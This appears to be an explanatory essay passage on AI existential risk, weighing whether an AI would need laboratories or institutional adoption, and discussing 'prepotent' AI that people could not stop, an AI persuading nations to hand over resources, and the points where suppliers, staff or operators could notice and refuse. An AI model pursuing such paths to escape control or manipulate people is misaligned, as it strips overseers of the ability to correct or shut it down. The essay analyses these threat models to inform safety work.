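Laboratory work takes time, equipment and usually people, so an AI that could do without it would need much less from society. The Nanofactory theorists' own simulations show why that is difficult. In one, their best tool failed four times out of five to leave its atoms in place. In a later, more detailed simulation, it worked every time. titotal doubts the later result, and only an experiment could have shown which simulation was right.

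Small errors also add up. Suppose that a design has 200 parts, that all of them must work, and that the AI's predictions about each part are independent:

| Chance that the AI is right about each part | Chance that the whole design works first time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

An AI would therefore need extraordinary accuracy to succeed without testing. It could need less by choosing designs that tolerate error, as engineers do when they build pipes that work however the water swirls inside them. But engineers usually find out which designs tolerate error by trying them. On the other hand, predicting the shapes of proteins once looked as if it might need endless laboratory work, and AI now predicts many of them well.

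Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to run some physical experiments, but they don't think this would delay a superintelligence much. The delay would depend on how many rounds of testing the AI needed. If each round took three days, 10 rounds would take a month and 200 would take about 20 months. Running tests side by side would save time but require a bigger laboratory, which more people might notice.

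Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to work out how long a highly capable AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need. Turchin observes that many people consider both superintelligence and this kind of nanotechnology unlikely, and so think the combination less likely still. They are right, but multiplying the two separate probabilities would underestimate the combined chance, because a superintelligence would make the technology more likely. If someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance and thinks it would have a 30% chance of developing such machines, the combined chance is 3%, even if people alone would almost certainly fail.

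Self-replicating machines are the most plausible pathway that would need very little from society once it had begun, but whether they are feasible is an open question. An AI would still need a laboratory to make the first one.

### Does AI need institutions to adopt it?

Many researchers think the search for a pathway without society starts from a mistaken picture of technology. They treat AI risk as sociotechnical, which means technology and institutions produce it together. *The Missing Variable* (2025) defines a sociotechnical system as one with interdependent social and technical parts, including its operators, organizations, work processes and surroundings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and Geiger, 2026) draws on past disasters to argue that engineers must analyse this whole system, because making each component reliable is not enough.

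*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) applies the idea to existential risk. It describes advanced AI as amplifying human strategies and incentives, and attributes the danger to institutions that can't adapt quickly enough. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize relationships between people, and consider it a category error to treat the models as future agents with their own motives.

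Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential more seriously than that comparison might suggest. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the speed of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait for clinical trials unless regulators find faster ways to test new drugs.

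They classify views about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously people take the obstacles to its use. They define technological determinism as accepting the potential while ignoring the obstacles, and they accuse both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics of it. They also criticize people who defend existing institutions against any change.

A good deal of history supports this view. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that where safety is critical, use of a new technology can lag decades behind its invention. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), the policy researcher Andrea Castagna says that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex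 Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose whether to use a technology as well as whether to invent it.

The risk of extinction, however, depends less on the average speed of adoption than on the speed of the fastest adopter. Most hospitals could take 30 years to adopt AI while one company automates its factories in three. A person misusing AI doesn't need institutions to adopt it. The door metaphor also works less well for a technology that might prevent people from going back than for one they can stop using.

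*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. A critic would do better to explain how an AI could make adoption unnecessary.

### AI that society could not stop

Critch and the AI researcher David Krueger attempt this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. Such a system would not have to be superintelligent, just as a virus can kill a far cleverer animal by getting past the animal's immune system and multiplying. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might be enough to make a system prepotent, and each would require something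 different from society.

| Ability | What the AI could do | What it would need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Technological autonomy | Outperform the world's best scientists and engineers combined | Laboratories and factories, until it could build its own |
| Fast replication | Copy itself and consume resources before people could intervene | Possibly only a start |
| Social skill | Persuade nations to give up control of their resources | People who listen and have resources to give |

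An AI that relied on social skill would work entirely through society, at least at first. If it still needed people to run power stations, and everyone agreed to stop it, those workers could walk out. The AI would not be prepotent unless the walkout came too late to prevent the damage. Persuasion alone would make an AI prepotent only once people had given up so much that changing their minds no longer helped.

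Critch and Krueger argue that people would probably not survive prepotent AI unless its developers took great care. Humans need oxygen, drinkable water, suitable temperatures and complex food, while machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Any single change that would kill everyone may be unlikely, but an unstoppable process could violate many of these requirements. They compare the result to a planet chosen at random, which would almost certainly be unfit for humans.

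The comparison is too pessimistic, because an AI would start from a habitable planet, and its developers would not choose its goals at random. Critch and Krueger partly allow for this by saying coordinated safety work would reduce the danger, though they don't estimate by how much.

Critch and Krueger make a stronger case that prepotent AI is possible. They see no reason why evolution should have made humans the best possible controllers of their environment. That is a sound reply to anyone who thinks AI must always depend on adoption, but it doesn't show that an AI could become prepotent without being adopted first. Critch and Krueger also note that a system might become prepotent after people have started using it. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right only up to that point.

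Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that leading AI agents produced in an open-ended test. Inventing new physical technology would take such open-ended research, so the result is some evidence that technological autonomy had not arrived by late 2026. AI was improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### Where people could notice or refuse

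People have chances to stop a pathway that depends on them, but they have to recognize what they are part of. In 2016, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, about AI causing extinction. He replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues think he underestimated the difficulty, and note that he has since become more worried.

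| Point of dependence | Who could refuse | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Developers, investors and governments | They may not recognize a dangerous system, or may fear that a rival will build it |
| Means | Suppliers, banks, laboratory staff and factory workers | Each may see only an ordinary order |
| Spread | Travellers, network operators and health agencies | The harm may move before anyone understands it |
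| Upkeep | Power companies, chip makers and data-centre staff | Other people may rely on the same AI |

The psychologist Steven Pinker's simple advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer, "don't build one", may be hard to follow. Swoboda and colleagues point out that abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers understand little of how their systems work, and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023. There also may not be a single builder who could refuse. In an example from Critch and Krueger, one group runs an AI that lacks some crucial ability, another group publishes an algorithm, and the AI finds the algorithm and uses it to gain the ability, without either group having knowingly built a dangerous system.

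More people get a chance to notice if an AI needs outside help to obtain its means. Suppose that each supplier has an independent 10% chance of realizing that something is wrong. With 20 suppliers, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of noticing something wrong, the chance that at least one notices is 88% with 20 suppliers but only 27% with three. Automation that replaces outside suppliers therefore removes possible witnesses as well as workers. But the suppliers' chances may not be independent. If every order looks innocent, 20 suppliers may be no more likely to notice than three. A supplier who does notice also needs someone to report it to.

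People also need time and a workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence: people detect a danger, understand it, decide what to do and then act. A company could have the legal right to switch off an AI but hesitate because hospitals or payment systems depend on it. Backup systems, and staff who still know how to do the work, would make it easier to switch the AI off. Automatic limits can also respond to a warning sign before anyone understands the cause.

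People can also see a danger that isn't there. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they believe about a situation, as when customers ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. A false alarm about AI could lead people to shut down something useful, and repeated false alarms could make them ignore a real danger.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Food reserves, spare equipment and communities that can feed themselves would help people survive even if nobody had recognized the danger in time. They would help less against a self-sufficient AI that was searching for survivors.

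The slow loss of influence that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* may remove many of these chances long before then. A company that automates its last power station or warehouse may only want to save money, but it also removes staff who could have refused to keep a dangerous system running. Critch and Krueger mention a further possibility, in which humanity could prevent its extinction at every point but never does.
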